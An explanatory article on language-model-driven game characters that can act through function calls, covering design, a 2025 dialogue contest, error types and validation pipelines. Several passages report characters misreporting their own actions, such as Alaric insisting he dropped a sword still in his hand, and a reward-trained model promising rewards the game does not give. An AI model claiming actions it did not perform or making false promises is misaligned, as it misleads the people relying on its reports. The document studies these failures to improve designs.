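# Game characters run by language models that can act on the game world: persuasion, betrayal and unintended actions

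## Game characters that talk and game characters that act

A non-player character, or NPC, is a figure in a game that no player controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard at a gate, an enemy soldier or a companion who follows the player. The term comes from tabletop role-playing games, where a human referee, the game master, speaks and acts for everyone the players meet. In a video game a program does this, and for decades it followed a script that the designers had finished before release. In the last few years some developers have given part of the work to a language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT.

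Some game characters run by language models only talk, while others can also change the game by selling an item, attacking somebody, declaring war or breaking an alliance. These characters now appear in research prototypes, commercial games such as *Where Winds Meet*, and fan-made modifications (mods) such as AI Influence for the medieval war game *Bannerlord*.

### How a scripted character works

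Designers traditionally write a character's talk and actions separately. They usually write the talk as a dialogue tree, in which the player picks a line from a menu, the character gives the answer a writer prepared for that line, and a new menu opens. An innkeeper's menu might offer "Ask about the missing caravan" and "Say goodbye", and asking about the caravan might lead to a further choice about the bandits. The game never has to interpret the player's own words, and a writer has read every sentence the innkeeper can say.

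Many games control what a character does with a behaviour tree, a branching list of possible actions in order of priority. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes the one that the studio Bungie built for its science-fiction shooter. The program goes down the list, tests whether each behaviour makes sense, and runs the first that does. It keeps repeating this, so a more urgent behaviour can interrupt a less urgent one. An allied soldier, for example, has three entries in this order: get into a vehicle if the player is in it, fight, get into any vehicle. The soldier therefore keeps fighting beside an empty jeep but gets in when the player drives up.

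The full tree in *Halo 2* held about 50 behaviours, some of which the game added only in response to particular events. When a squad's leader dies, the game adds a "flee" option to the tree of each nearby follower for a second or two. The follower flees only if no behaviour higher on the list applies. Bungie used the same method to give characters personality, so the cowardly aliens called grunts have far more triggers for retreat than other characters.

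Isla feared that a character could become so complicated that it would seem to act "randomly" rather than "intentionally". Players should be able to guess why a grunt ran away, and designers should be able to find the line that made it run. A scripted character can have bugs, and its rules can combine in ways nobody planned, but if a scripted ally betrays the player, it does so because someone at the studio wrote the betrayal.

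### What a language model adds

Gallotta, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Games*, define a language model broadly as a model trained on text to produce text in response to other text. They use "large" for models starting with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. With such a model in a game, a player can ask a ferryman "Have you seen my brother?" and get a fitting answer even though no writer foresaw the question.

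A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, a review of 42 research papers, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) found that the most common arrangement was to give a single model a persona, the recent conversation, a summary of the situation in the game and some rules. The model then returns a line of dialogue or a description of an action. For a blacksmith, the prompt might read: "You are Marta. You distrust soldiers. You have three swords for sale. The player has 40 gold. Never speak of the modern world." The player's latest words would come next.

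For most characters, the prompt is the model's only source of information about the game, and the model makes up whatever the prompt leaves out. Mian and colleagues cite a prototype whose developers found that short personality descriptions could not cover every situation, and that the GPT model behind the characters filled the gaps with unintended violence.

A game also keeps a record of what is true in its world, called the world state. It includes where the player stands, how much gold the player has and whether the captain of the guard is alive. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) stores the world state as a tree of structured text files. At the start of one scenario, the files place the player at the north gate of a town at 08:30 on day 1.

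To change that record, a model outputs a function call, a structured request that is more exact than a sentence. It gives the name and parameters of one action for the game to carry out. When a player walks into a tavern in Huang and colleagues' system, the action is named "move" and has one parameter, the new position "rusty anchor tavern". Marta's action might be named "sell item" and have parameters for the sword, the buyer and the price. Ordinary game code then either carries out the request or rejects it.

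A character's words can differ from the game's record. If Marta says "Here is your sword" without a function call, the player does not receive a sword. Huang and colleagues argue that in nearly all existing worlds run by language models, the narration describes events that no checked record confirms. Their framework reduces the problem but does not remove it. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other because no file recorded which hand it was missing from.

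In an older design, conventional software alone keeps the record of the game world. *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative* (Peng, Quaye and colleagues, 2024) presents *DejaBoom!*, a text mystery in which the player relives the same day in a village and tries to prevent an explosion. The language model GPT-4 writes the dialogue for five villagers. When the player types an action, a fixed game program either executes it or returns a failure message, such as that it does not recognise the verb. GPT-4 can phrase this message nicely but cannot make the failed action succeed.

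### Speaking, acting, or both

Systems differ in how much of this machinery the model controls. In *The Interview*, a detective game that Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) built for *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, the player is a candidate for a job as a homicide detective and questions two suspects aloud: Sarah, who is guilty, and her lover Mark, who confesses falsely to protect her. A senior detective looks on. GPT-4o generates only the dialogue of these three characters, so Sarah can lie but cannot destroy evidence.

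Other systems act without holding a conversation. Voyager, which Gallotta and colleagues describe, plays the building game *Minecraft*. GPT-4 sets a goal and writes a small program to reach it, with skills such as "Attack nearest zombie", and other software turns the program into key presses and mouse movements. Voyager is more like a player than a villager, but a model can also choose a companion's actions. *An LLM-Based Behavior Agent with Natural Language Personality Control* replaces a companion's behaviour tree in the role-playing game *Rudantara* with a model. Software builds a prompt from the companion's personality traits, the state of the game and the surroundings, and the model chooses what the companion does.

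Other characters both speak and act. *Brains on the Battlefield* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), the outline of a November talk by Murali Mantravadi of the chip company Qualcomm, describes squad-mates for the shooter *Starship Troopers: Extermination* that take spoken orders. The model turns an order into a plan for the squad that contains dialogue and executable actions. The game's existing systems still handle movement and other low-level mechanics, so the model can send a soldier to the wall without planning each step.

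Players have already tried something similar in a major commercial game, the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, for which the Korean company Krafton built an AI teammate called PUBG Ally. According to NVIDIA, whose software it uses, Ally combines speech recognition, a small 2-billion-parameter language model and a synthetic voice, and it entered public beta on 17 June 2026. In the beta, each player formed a team of two with a character named Ella. According to Krafton's announcement, quoted by Insider Gaming, players could talk with Ella about movement, collecting items and strategy. Krafton's Hyunseung Kim discussed the live deployment at a conference in November, and AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) describes the aim as a teammate that can communicate, coordinate and act in real time.

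It is harder to build a character that both talks and acts well than one that does only one of these well. Kalogiros (2026) complains in *I Built an AI Companion That Actually Plays With You* that existing frameworks for model-driven characters are good at talk, far less reliable at performing actions and terrible at complex instructions. Kalogiros gives no measurements and is promoting an alternative, a dog named Varkos that fights and fetches in the fantasy game *Skyrim*.

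Combining conversation with action matters because it lets a player's words change the game world. A system that acts without conversation can make equally bad moves, but players can't persuade it to make them. If Marta falsely claims that the king is dead, a player can ignore her or ask somebody else. But if she gives away her stock or attacks a customer, she changes the game for everyone in it, including players who never met her.

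Seemingly harmless talk can still lead to harmful action. Most designs feed recent conversation back into the next prompt, so a false statement that the player ignored may still be in the prompt when the model chooses an action. Mian and colleagues warn that in a shared game, a hostile player could alter a character's state in ways that affect all later players in that session. They had no examples to cite because every design they reviewed assumes a single player.

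### How many systems of each kind

The best available count comes from Mian and colleagues, who searched three academic libraries for papers published between January 2022 and February 2026 and screened 377 records. (They report 384 before removing seven duplicates, but their totals for the three libraries already add up to 377.) Two reviewers read the titles and abstracts and dropped 327 records as irrelevant. They scored the other 50 on five questions, including whether the paper describes its model clearly and whether it tests the system in any way, and excluded the eight that scored below 3 out of 5, which left 42 papers.

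In 15 of the 42 papers, the model produces only speech. In another 15, it also produces commands that the game engine executes. Ten cover systems meant mainly to complete tasks rather than converse. The study does not account for the other two papers.

The middle figure probably overstates how many characters a player can talk into doing something. The reviewers counted agents in simulated worlds as well as characters in games, and only 20 of the 42 papers concern player-facing systems. The speech-and-action group includes a simulated job fair and *Killer on Board*, a murder mystery in which, by the reviewers' own description, a language model handles the dialogue and a behaviour tree handles changes of state. On the other hand, the search left out industry technical reports, so a count like this may never include commercial products such as PUBG Ally.

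The study lists 20 papers with a "tool-using agent" under architecture but only seven with "tool/function calling" under components, and the reviewers don't explain the difference. The smaller number may cover only models that use a dedicated function-calling feature, while other systems write a command as structured text for the game to interpret. Of the 42 papers, 33 ask the model for structured output of some kind. This explanation is a guess, and neither 20 nor seven is a reliable count of the characters that can request actions.

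Only two papers describe a system with a working runtime guardrail, a safety component that operates while the game is running. The rest treat safety as a known limitation or rely on instructions in the prompt. One of the two systems is a simulation that teaches children about safety, and Mian and colleagues note that nobody has stress-tested it against hostile input. The other is *Killer on Board*, by Oudrup, Krog and colleagues (2026), who report mediocre results in their final experiment and say that the game did not fully reconcile a coherent story with the player's freedom.

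The other 40 systems may still limit what the model can do. The study counts rules and limits on output separately and finds them in 29 papers. A rule that the blacksmith may sell only what she owns differs from a filter for dangerous content, though a designer may need both.

### When a surprise is a fault

Designer intent is what the makers of a game wanted a character to do or never do, whether or not they wrote it down. Much of it goes unwritten, just as nobody tells a human actor playing a blacksmith not to give the whole shop away. Emergent gameplay consists of events that follow from a game's rules and characters but that nobody scripted. If a player tells Marta a sad story about a dead father and she hands over a sword for nothing, that is emergent gameplay. Whether it is also a fault depends on what the designers wanted from Marta, which can't be determined from the event alone.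 There is also no score to judge her by because, as Gallotta and colleagues point out, an NPC never plays to win.

Mian and colleagues found that 23 of the 42 papers they reviewed name the conflict between control and emergent behaviour as an open problem. One system they describe favours control by having the model write several versions of each line before the game launches. A simple algorithm picks among them during play, so no line can surprise the studio. But the character cannot respond to anything the studio did not foresee, and the ability to do so was the reason for using a language model.

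Figueiredo and Elumeze argue that players demand both believability and surprise. They had ten people play *The Interview* with a tightly constrained prompt and with a loose one. The players reported no reliable difference, though they noticed delays and contradictions. Ten players are too few to rule out a modest effect. The researchers then redesigned the tight prompt and had a language model judge the resulting dialogue. It rated the senior detective, who gives out the facts of the case, as more consistent than before, but the two suspects as less believable.

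If that result holds up with human players, the right amount of freedom depends on the character's role, so a studio cannot use one setting for the whole cast. But Sarah and Mark could only talk, and the experiment does not show how much freedom players would enjoy in a suspect who could also lock the door or shoot the detective.

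## How a model turns a conversation into a proposed action

Suppose a player comes to Marta's smithy with 150 gold, sees a steel longsword priced at 120, and says, "I'll take the longsword." The language model playing Marta can only produce text, so it can't take the money or hand over the sword itself. The software around it has to give the model a list of what is for sale, get back a request in a form the game can read, and then have Marta comment on the result.

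### One turn at the smithy

The software first assembles the prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model Fusion with Multi-LoRA Inference for Tool-Enhanced Game Dialogue Agents*, list what one contest supplied for each turn: a description of the game's world, the character's persona and role, the place, time and weather, and facts about roughly 20 weapons in the shop. The rest of the prompt is the earlier conversation and the player's latest sentence. For Marta, the most useful line would be "steel longsword, 120 gold".

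The earlier conversation matters because players leave things out. If the player asked about the longsword a minute ago and now says "I'll take it", the latest sentence alone does not identify the item. When a player clicks on a sword and says "that one", the game has to add the selected item's name to the prompt.

The prompt also lists the functions on offer, and a designer may offer different functions to different characters. Each definition has a name, a description and a list of parameters. Marta's function for selling could look like this:

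```
{
  "name": "sell_item",
  "description": "Sell one item to a customer who has agreed to buy it.",
  "parameters": {
    "item_name": "text, the exact name of an item in stock",
    "buyer": "text, the customer's name",
    "price": "whole number, in gold"
  }
}
```

Marta might have other functions too. *Efficient Tool-Calling Multi-Expert NPC Agent for Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue* (Nuriyev, 2025) reproduces two from the contest. "Check price" looks up a weapon's price and returns it, while "equip" changes the game state and returns nothing.

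The model then writes its answer piece by piece, as it would write dialogue, but its training has taught it to use a fixed format when one of the listed functions fits the request. "I'll take the longsword" fits the description of "sell item" better than that of "check price". The model copies the item's name and price from the stock list and identifies the buyer from the conversation:

```
{
  "name": "sell_item",
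  "parameters": {
    "item_name": "steel longsword",
    "buyer": "player",
    "price": 120
  }
}
```

At this point the player still has 150 gold and Marta still has the sword. The call is a proposal, which the game's code will check before transferring either one. Once the game has carried out or refused the sale, the software adds the result to a new prompt and runs the model again to write Marta's line.

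In *Deflanderization for Game Dialogue*, Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues (2025) first ask the model for a function call, then run the function, then ask the model for the dialogue. Wang, Chen and colleagues also write a different prompt for each stage. The first prompt tells the model that it is "a helpful assistant" and lists the weapons. The persona appears only in the second, with the result of the call. They left it out of the first because irrelevant background made the calls worse. As a result, the character's personality can affect what she says about a sale but doesn't directly affect whether she makes it. If Marta's dislike of soldiers appeared only in her persona, she would still sell to a soldier in this system, though she could complain about it afterwards.

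Many turns need no function. Nuriyev handles them by adding a fake function named "reply" to the list. If the model picks it, the software immediately stops the model and passes the turn to a version that only talks.

A model may also call a function when the player has not explicitly asked for anything. *MCPDial* (Alavi, Rao and colleagues, 2024) compiles conversations for *Minecraft* with 20 standard functions, such as "drop item", which needs the item's name, and "come to the player", which needs no further information. In one conversation, a frantic beginner complains of having no pickaxe, armour or shelter, and a kindly forest dweller responds by dropping a wooden pickaxe and some planks. GPT-3.5 wrote most of these conversations and inserted the calls afterwards, so they are training examples rather than records of play. They still show why a model has to work out what the player wants,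 rather than just match words, when it chooses a function. The player can influence what the model concludes.

### The 2025 challenge

The Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge 2025 gives the most detailed public picture of how well models turn conversations into proposed actions in a game. Researchers from Sony and two universities organised it on the competition platform AIcrowd between April and June 2025. Its characters were merchants in a weapon shop and receptionists at a guild that hands out quests.

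AIcrowd describes three tasks. In Task 1, the character had to call functions where necessary and use the results in its reply. Task 2 tested conversation in character, with no functions to call. Task 3 required a single system to do both, and the organisers scored it on the tests for the first two tasks.

Teams could enter either of two tracks. In the GPU track they could train and submit their own model, which ran on one NVIDIA L40S graphics card with 48 GB of memory and had seven seconds per turn. The API track had the same time limit but allowed only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Teams there could change the prompts and the surrounding software but not train the model. They had two requests per turn, with at most 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 200 of output.

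The automatic tests used prepared conversations instead of live players. For each turn, the organisers had prepared a reference reply and reference function calls. AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process* explains that the Task 1 score averages two numbers. One measures how well the function names, parameter names and values match the reference, with some leeway for values that need not match exactly. The other, called BLEURT, measures how closely the character's reply resembles the reference reply. A score of 0.64 therefore does not mean that 64% of the calls were right. The score also can't measure what a determined customer could persuade a merchant to do, because the customer's lines were fixed in advance.

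For Task 2 a language model scored the replies, and the organisers averaged its score with the BLEURT score. Human judges then compared the eight best teams in pairs on reply quality and consistency with the facts of the game.

AIcrowd's *Winners & Call for Paper* gives the final results. Wang, Chen and colleagues at the games company NetEase won Task 1 in the GPU track with 0.640. Another team had the same total but a lower score for its functions. Nuriyev came third with 0.632. The best score in the API track was 0.575.

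*Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* (Huang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) and *Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025) each explain another entry's methods in detail. The table shows what four teams changed and how their Task 1 scores changed. Qwen3-14B is a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Team | Model | Change | Task 1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
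| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Added the earlier conversation | 0.457 to 0.478 |
| | | Trained on contest data and averaged several versions of the model | 0.478 to 0.536 |
| | | Added the list of weapons | 0.536 to 0.682 |
| Huang, Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Shortened prompts and repaired calls | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| | | Rewarded correct calls in training | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | Shortened prompts and repaired calls | 0.46 to 0.55 |
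| Buakhaw and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Reduced role-play, cut the world description and added sample dialogue | 0.422 to 0.586 |
| Ruangtanusak and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Added strict rules for calls | 0.442 to 0.531 |

The contest had several rounds with different test conversations, so gains within a team's entry are more informative than differences between teams. Some of these scores come from earlier rounds and are higher than the same team's final result.

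Wang, Chen and colleagues, who won Task 1 in the GPU track, raised their score by 0.146 when they added the weapon list to the prompt for the function call. This was more than twice the gain from fine-tuning. They found that the list helped the model fill in parameters, presumably because it could copy weapon names instead of guessing them.

But more text did not always help. Huang, Lei and colleagues had to fit GPT-4o-mini's 2,000-token limit, so their software ranked the functions by relevance to the player's last sentence and dropped up to three of the least relevant when the prompt was too long. The risk is that the model cannot call a function that the software has removed. After the model answered, ordinary code edited its calls by changing ">" to "more than", merging several small lookups into one, and removing conflicting actions such as selling an equipped item.

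In the GPU track the same team also used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good attempts. The model tried each turn five times, and the training strengthened the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward combined precision, the share of the model's calls that were correct, with recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

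If the reference contains only the sale of the longsword and the model both checks the price and sells the sword, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so the reward is 2/3. A model that correctly makes no call receives the full reward of 1. The team had earlier trained Qwen3-14B to imitate about 30,000 dialogues, nearly all written by GPT-4o, which lowered its score by 0.03.

Buakhaw and colleagues blamed part of the problem on overacting. They named their remedy "deflanderization" after Ned Flanders, a character in *The Simpsons* who became a caricature of himself over the years. They prompted the model to answer briefly and without exaggerated role-play. This change alone raised the Task 1 score only from 0.422 to 0.436. A version that also left out the world description and included two turns of sample dialogue scored 0.586, but a similar combination in the same paper scored 0.429, so it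 is hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

### Four kinds of error

In the most common failure that Ruangtanusak and colleagues describe, the model makes no call when it should. For example, Marta says "A fine choice!" but the sword stays on the wall. In the 13 turns they examined from Task 1, the model missed a call in six, and in five of those six the character had started chatting in its role instead of acting. To fix this, they required the model to attempt the call before writing any dialogue.

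The opposite error is making a call nobody asked for. When a player asked about a weapon called the Hunter's Bow and how strong it was, the model made two lookups, although one was enough. The extra lookup wastes only a little time, but if a player merely admires the longsword and the model proposes a sale, the player could lose 120 gold. A score that counts unnecessary calls weights both mistakes equally, even though the second matters more to the player.

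The model can also choose the wrong function, for example by looking up the price when the player has already agreed to pay it. Sometimes it invents a function. If Marta's model calls "haggle" and no such function exists, the game has nothing to run.

Finally, the model can choose the right function but give it the wrong parameters. Ruangtanusak and colleagues saw the model write "item_names" where the definition had "item_name", which is enough to make a call fail. A wrong value can be worse because the call may still work. With two longswords in stock, "longsword" could mean either one, and a price of 12 is a valid number even if the correct price is 120. Ruangtanusak and colleagues instruct the model to ask the player when a request is unclear rather than guess.

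The small models got function names right more often than parameters. On the contest's training data, Buakhaw and colleagues' best prompt produced exactly the right function name in 71.4% of cases and exactly the right parameters in 35.9%. Ruangtanusak and colleagues report 30.8% for names and 23.1% for parameters with their best prompt, or 71.4% and 64.3% if partly correct answers count. The 30.8% and 23.1% figures match 4 and 3 out of 13, so they may be based on very few turns.

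Software can rule out some of these errors. *HobbyLM* (2026), a paper on a family of very small models, allowed only valid function and parameter names in the output. Invented parameters fell from 3.8% to zero, but the share of completely correct calls did not change. The model still chose valid functions that were wrong for the request, or wrote "us" where the reference answer had "US".

The contest's models were small even in 2025, and newer ones do much better. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares six models, including versions of Gemini, Gemma, DeepSeek and Kimi, in an assistant that calls functions to answer questions. All six produced output in the required form on essentially every test case. Two of the three leading models filled in parameters with about 96% accuracy. The three leaders differed more in how often they made unneeded calls, with rates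 from 2.3% to 9.3%. When the user had left out required information, the six models' accuracy ranged from 50% to 91%, though on only 34 cases.

Unlike players dealing with a merchant, users of a medical assistant have no reason to trick it into a bargain. Still, the figures suggest that a current model would rarely garble the call for the longsword. It would more often misjudge whether the player had agreed to buy, or which sword the player meant.

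The format of the call also still affects accuracy. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tests 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on calls written as structured text like Marta's and as program code. On average, code was 14.1 percentage points less accurate for requests that needed several calls at once, but 10 points more accurate in another category. A studio whose merchants sell a sword, a shield and a helmet in a single sale would have to test both formats.

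### When words and actions disagree

A character that speaks without acting, or before it knows whether its action worked, can tell the player something false. An early *Minecraft* system from 2022 treated every function as successful, so if the function for handing over an item failed, the character still told the player that it had given the item.

Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, tried to fix this by adding each function's result to the prompt for the model's next reply. Their two characters, the healer Elena and the adventurer Alaric, run on GPT-4. The prompt also contains examples of what to say. For instance, if the game returns "do not have iron_pickaxe", Elena should apologise for not having the pickaxe with her.

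The researchers then had 28 volunteers play a short quest in which Elena sends the player to rescue Alaric from an island. Once, when Elena failed to hand over some cobblestone, she said she didn't know why and suggested trying again. Players wrote in the survey afterwards that such honesty made the errors easier to accept. No comparison group played without the returned results, so the study couldn't measure how many false statements the change prevented.

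The repair did not prevent every case. Alaric promises a rare sword as a reward, and in one session he said he was handing it over while it stayed in his hand. When the player pointed this out, Alaric apologised but insisted that he had already dropped the sword, and told the player to look on the ground. The player could still see it in his hand, so Alaric apologised again and once more claimed to hand it over. It is unclear from the published log whether the model had called the function. If it hadn't, there was no result to return, and the repair could not have helped.

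Asking the model for the call before the dialogue, as the contest teams did, removes one cause of such false statements, but the call also has to be the right one. Ruangtanusak and colleagues give the example of a player who asks to join a quest to escort merchants. At first the model made no call and the character replied, "Great! You are accepted." Under the new rules the model called "check basic info" for the quest, and the character then confirmed that the player had joined. The researchers present this as a success, but judging by its name, the function only looks up information, so the player may still not have joined the quest.

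The contest could not test how characters respond to a refusal either, at least for functions like "equip" that return nothing. If Marta's sale works the same way, the model that writes her next line gets no information about whether the player received the sword. A designer who wants her to be truthful has to make every action return a result, even when it fails, preferably with a reason.

Nuriyev found that the unmodified Qwen3 model sometimes received correct facts but left some of them out of its reply to the player. When asked about a sword, the model might receive the price, the attack value and a note that the sword was good for night battles, but mention only the attack value. Nuriyev trained a separate version of the model just to put results into words.

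Training can also encourage a model to promise rewards that the game doesn't offer. Huang, Lei and colleagues rewarded their model for role-play that another language model rated highly. When asked what the guild paid for quests, the trained model promised gold, possibly rare items, and even a unique weapon as a bonus. The reference answer was that the guild pays only in gold, so a player who believed the promise would finish the quest and receive no weapon. The rating model chose the trained version over the original in 85.4% of comparisons, but the trained version's Task 2 score in the contest did not improve.

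### How long the player waits

Running the model twice makes characters more truthful but slows their responses. In Mian and colleagues' review, 32 of the 42 papers treat speed as a concern, but only seven report measurements. Systems that used GPT-4 or GPT-4o over the internet took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond. The slowest was *DejaBoom!*, the village mystery with the repeating day, and 40% of its players named the delay as a problem.

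The model and the setting both affect the wait. In one system that writes new game behaviour during play, GPT-4 took 10.6 seconds in an open sandbox, and the newer GPT-4o took 5.2. In an escape room, they took 5.6 and 2.6 seconds.

The contest shows that a smaller model on a single graphics card can respond fast enough for conversation. Nuriyev's system answered in three seconds on average. To stay within the time limit, Nuriyev switched off Qwen3's ability to reason at length before answering. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a larger model that scored higher on Task 1 before any training (0.498 against 0.457), but dropped it because it exceeded the time limit in Task 2.

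A player's own computer may be much slower than the contest's card. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor typically needed 5 to 30 seconds per response. The developers therefore let it choose only the general strategy for a group of enemies. The game checks for a new strategy every five seconds and keeps the old one if no valid answer has arrived.

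In fast games, a good decision can come too late. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a shooter that keeps running while they generate their next action. If a model has no action ready, the game carries out a default one. Time pressure lowered all five models' results when they had to cooperate. The researchers also tried central coordination and extra reasoning software, but the added delay could cancel out the benefit.

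Mian and colleagues found that developers most often deal with delays by switching to a smaller or lighter model, as they did in 14 of the 42 papers. Four papers describe a scripted reaction, such as an idle animation, for when the model takes too long. For example, Marta could polish a blade while the player waits.

A few seconds' delay matters less in a shop than in a gunfight, but the shop can still change in that time. When the call for the longsword arrives, the prompt the model used to write it is several seconds old, and the player may have spent the gold elsewhere or another customer may have bought the sword.

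## How the game checks an action before it happens

When Marta's model requests a sale, ordinary game code decides whether the sale takes place, a step developers call validation. Letting the model edit the world state directly worked badly in an early experiment by Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, described in *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, in which GPT-4 ran a tabletop adventure as game master. In each of 30 tests, GPT-4 had to update the game's record after a short piece of play. It got 27% of the tests right on average when it rewrote the record itself, and 42% to 46% when it had to call functions such as "add item", depending on which functions it had.

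Sometimes a function call should fail. In one exchange, a player tried to drink a "Super Speed potion" but owned only a "Super Strength potion", so the call to "use item" failed. Newer models would probably do much better than GPT-4 on the 30 tests, but the potion check doesn't depend on how good the model is.

### Plan, diff, validate, apply

Huang and colleagues describe the most explicit version of this process, which they call Plan-Diff-Validate-Apply. Their example is a player who walks from the town square into a tavern.

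In the planning step, software gathers the part of the world state that matters for this turn: the player's position, the barkeep and guard nearby, and what the player typed. A model then returns narration and a "diff", a programmer's term for a list of differences between two versions. Each entry in the diff specifies a place in the world state, an operation and a new value. Here the only entry sets the player's position to the tavern. Code then checks each proposed change and writes the valid ones into the game's files.

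The condition for a valid change is:

Valid(δ) = SchemaOK(δ) ∧ PermOK(δ, c) ∧ RuleOK(δ, R)

Here δ is one proposed change, c is the part of the record that the actor may alter, R is the rules of the game, and ∧ means "and". A change is valid only if it has the right form, the actor has permission to make it, and the game's rules allow it. The move into the tavern passes because "position" is a real field that accepts a place, players may change their own position, and anyone can enter a public tavern without a skill test.

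The game keeps a list of the files that each actor may read and write, and blocks access to all others. If Marta's list includes her own stock but not the town's laws, no conversation with her can change the laws. This is a stronger guarantee than an instruction in her prompt to leave the laws alone. Mian and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 papers they reviewed rely on instructions about persona and role as a safety measure, which they describe as cheap but vulnerable to hostile input. In one system they reviewed, the designers remove parts of the scene from the description that the model receives, so that the code it writes can't affect them.

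### Selling the longsword for 80 gold

Suppose the steel longsword costs 120 gold and Marta may give a discount of at most 20%, so her lowest price is 0.8 × 120 = 96 gold. A player with only 80 gold offers all of it, and the model calls "sell item" with a price of 80, either because of the player's story or because it got the discount wrong.

The call has the right form, since the shop stocks a steel longsword and 80 is a whole number. Marta also has permission, because the sword is hers to sell. But 80 is less than 96, so the sale fails the rule check. The player keeps the gold and Marta keeps the sword. The table compares this call with some others she might make to the same player.

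| Marta's call | Form | Permission | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the longsword for "eighty" | Fails: the price must be a number | | |
| Sell the guard's longsword for 120 | Passes | Fails: the sword belongs to the guard | |
| Sell her longsword for 80 | Passes | Passes | Fails: the lowest price is 96 |
| Sell her longsword for 96 | Passes | Passes | Fails: the player has only 80 |
| Give away her longsword | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless a rule covers gifts |

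When a player buys the sword at its full price of 120 gold, the game subtracts 120 from the player's gold, adds 120 to Marta's, and gives the player the sword. If the game crashed after the first of these changes, the player would lose the gold without getting the sword. Huang and colleagues therefore have the game commit all the changes of a turn as a unit, so that if it fails to write any one of them, none takes effect.

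This doesn't quite make a sale all-or-nothing, however. The formula for the new world state is:

s(t+1) = Apply(s(t), {δ : Valid(δ)})

Here s(t) is the world state on turn t, and the braces contain only the changes that passed validation. Taken literally, the formula drops the invalid changes and commits the rest. If the payment is invalid because the player is short of gold, but the transfer of the sword is valid on its own, the player gets the sword for free. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the sale as a single change or add a rule that the sword moves only if the payment does.

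After each commit, the system adds an entry to an event log. The entry contains the turn, the actor, the kind of action, the changes that took effect, and a hash of the world state before and after. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and any edit to the data changes the code. If a penniless player somehow gets a longsword, a designer can find the turn in the log and see what Marta did. Rollback relies on the log to rebuild an earlier state of the world.

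### The gift that passes every check

A player who can't buy the sword for 80 gold can ask for it as a gift. Huang and colleagues list "give" among their examples of actions, alongside "move", "speak" and "inspect", and a village game would be strange without it. Marta's call to "give" has the right form because it names a real item and a real recipient, and she has permission because she owns the sword. The discount rule doesn't block the call because it applies only to sales. The player leaves with the sword and all 80 gold, although the designers had ruled out even selling it for 80.

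The developers could add a rule that merchants never give away stock. But Marta could then give the player 40 gold and sell the sword at the full price of 120. Both actions are valid, but together they have the same result as the forbidden sale at 80. A limit on the total value Marta may give any one customer would prevent both tricks and still let her give a beggar a cheap knife, but someone has to think of that limit first.

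So an action can pass validation even if nobody intended it. Validation can only enforce rules that somebody wrote, and Marta can combine her functions in any order a conversation leads to.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are "necessarily incomplete" and that nothing validates the narration. In their system, the model writes the narration and the proposed changes in the same response, so it can describe Marta handing over the sword before any code has checked the sale.

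There is little evidence yet of how well the pipeline works in play. About five people tested it informally over three months, mainly with models from one provider. The researchers then searched the play records for incidents that illustrate the design and found 15. Because they picked these incidents as illustrations, the set doesn't show how often validation stopped a bad change or let one through. They also made a small comparison with a single model that had no game engine, but another language model did the scoring, and the scores varied too much for them to report an effect. They have planned but not yet run a proper player study, in which each participant would play both the full system and a plain chat with no lasting world state.

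### Calls that always have the right form

Software can do the first of the three checks while the model is still writing, as it did when it limited *HobbyLM* to valid function and parameter names. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. Once the model has written "price" in a call to "sell item", the software lets it continue with digits but not letters, so the price can't come out as "eighty". If the format includes a list of permitted item names, the model also can't name a sword that isn't on the list.

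The big providers offer this as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees that calls contain every required field, each with the right type. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* offers a similar guarantee, with two exceptions: the model may refuse to answer for safety reasons, or a length limit may cut off the reply. A game therefore still needs a way to handle turns without a usable call. The technique is still rare in academic prototypes, appearing in only two of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed.

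Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five small models and 14 tasks. The share of outputs with the right form rose from between 79% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Some answers also became correct, for example where a model had written a price as text instead of a number. But one task called for both a web search and an email, and the smallest model made only the search call. The software accepted this because the format required at least one call, not both. Another model made both calls, but its email contained only the numbers one to five. A game merchant that left out a call in the same way as the smallest model might take an order for a sword and a shield and sell only the sword.

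As with *HobbyLM*, the constraint may not change the share of correct calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a change of 0.0 percentage points for a Llama model and a Mistral model that already formatted their calls properly.

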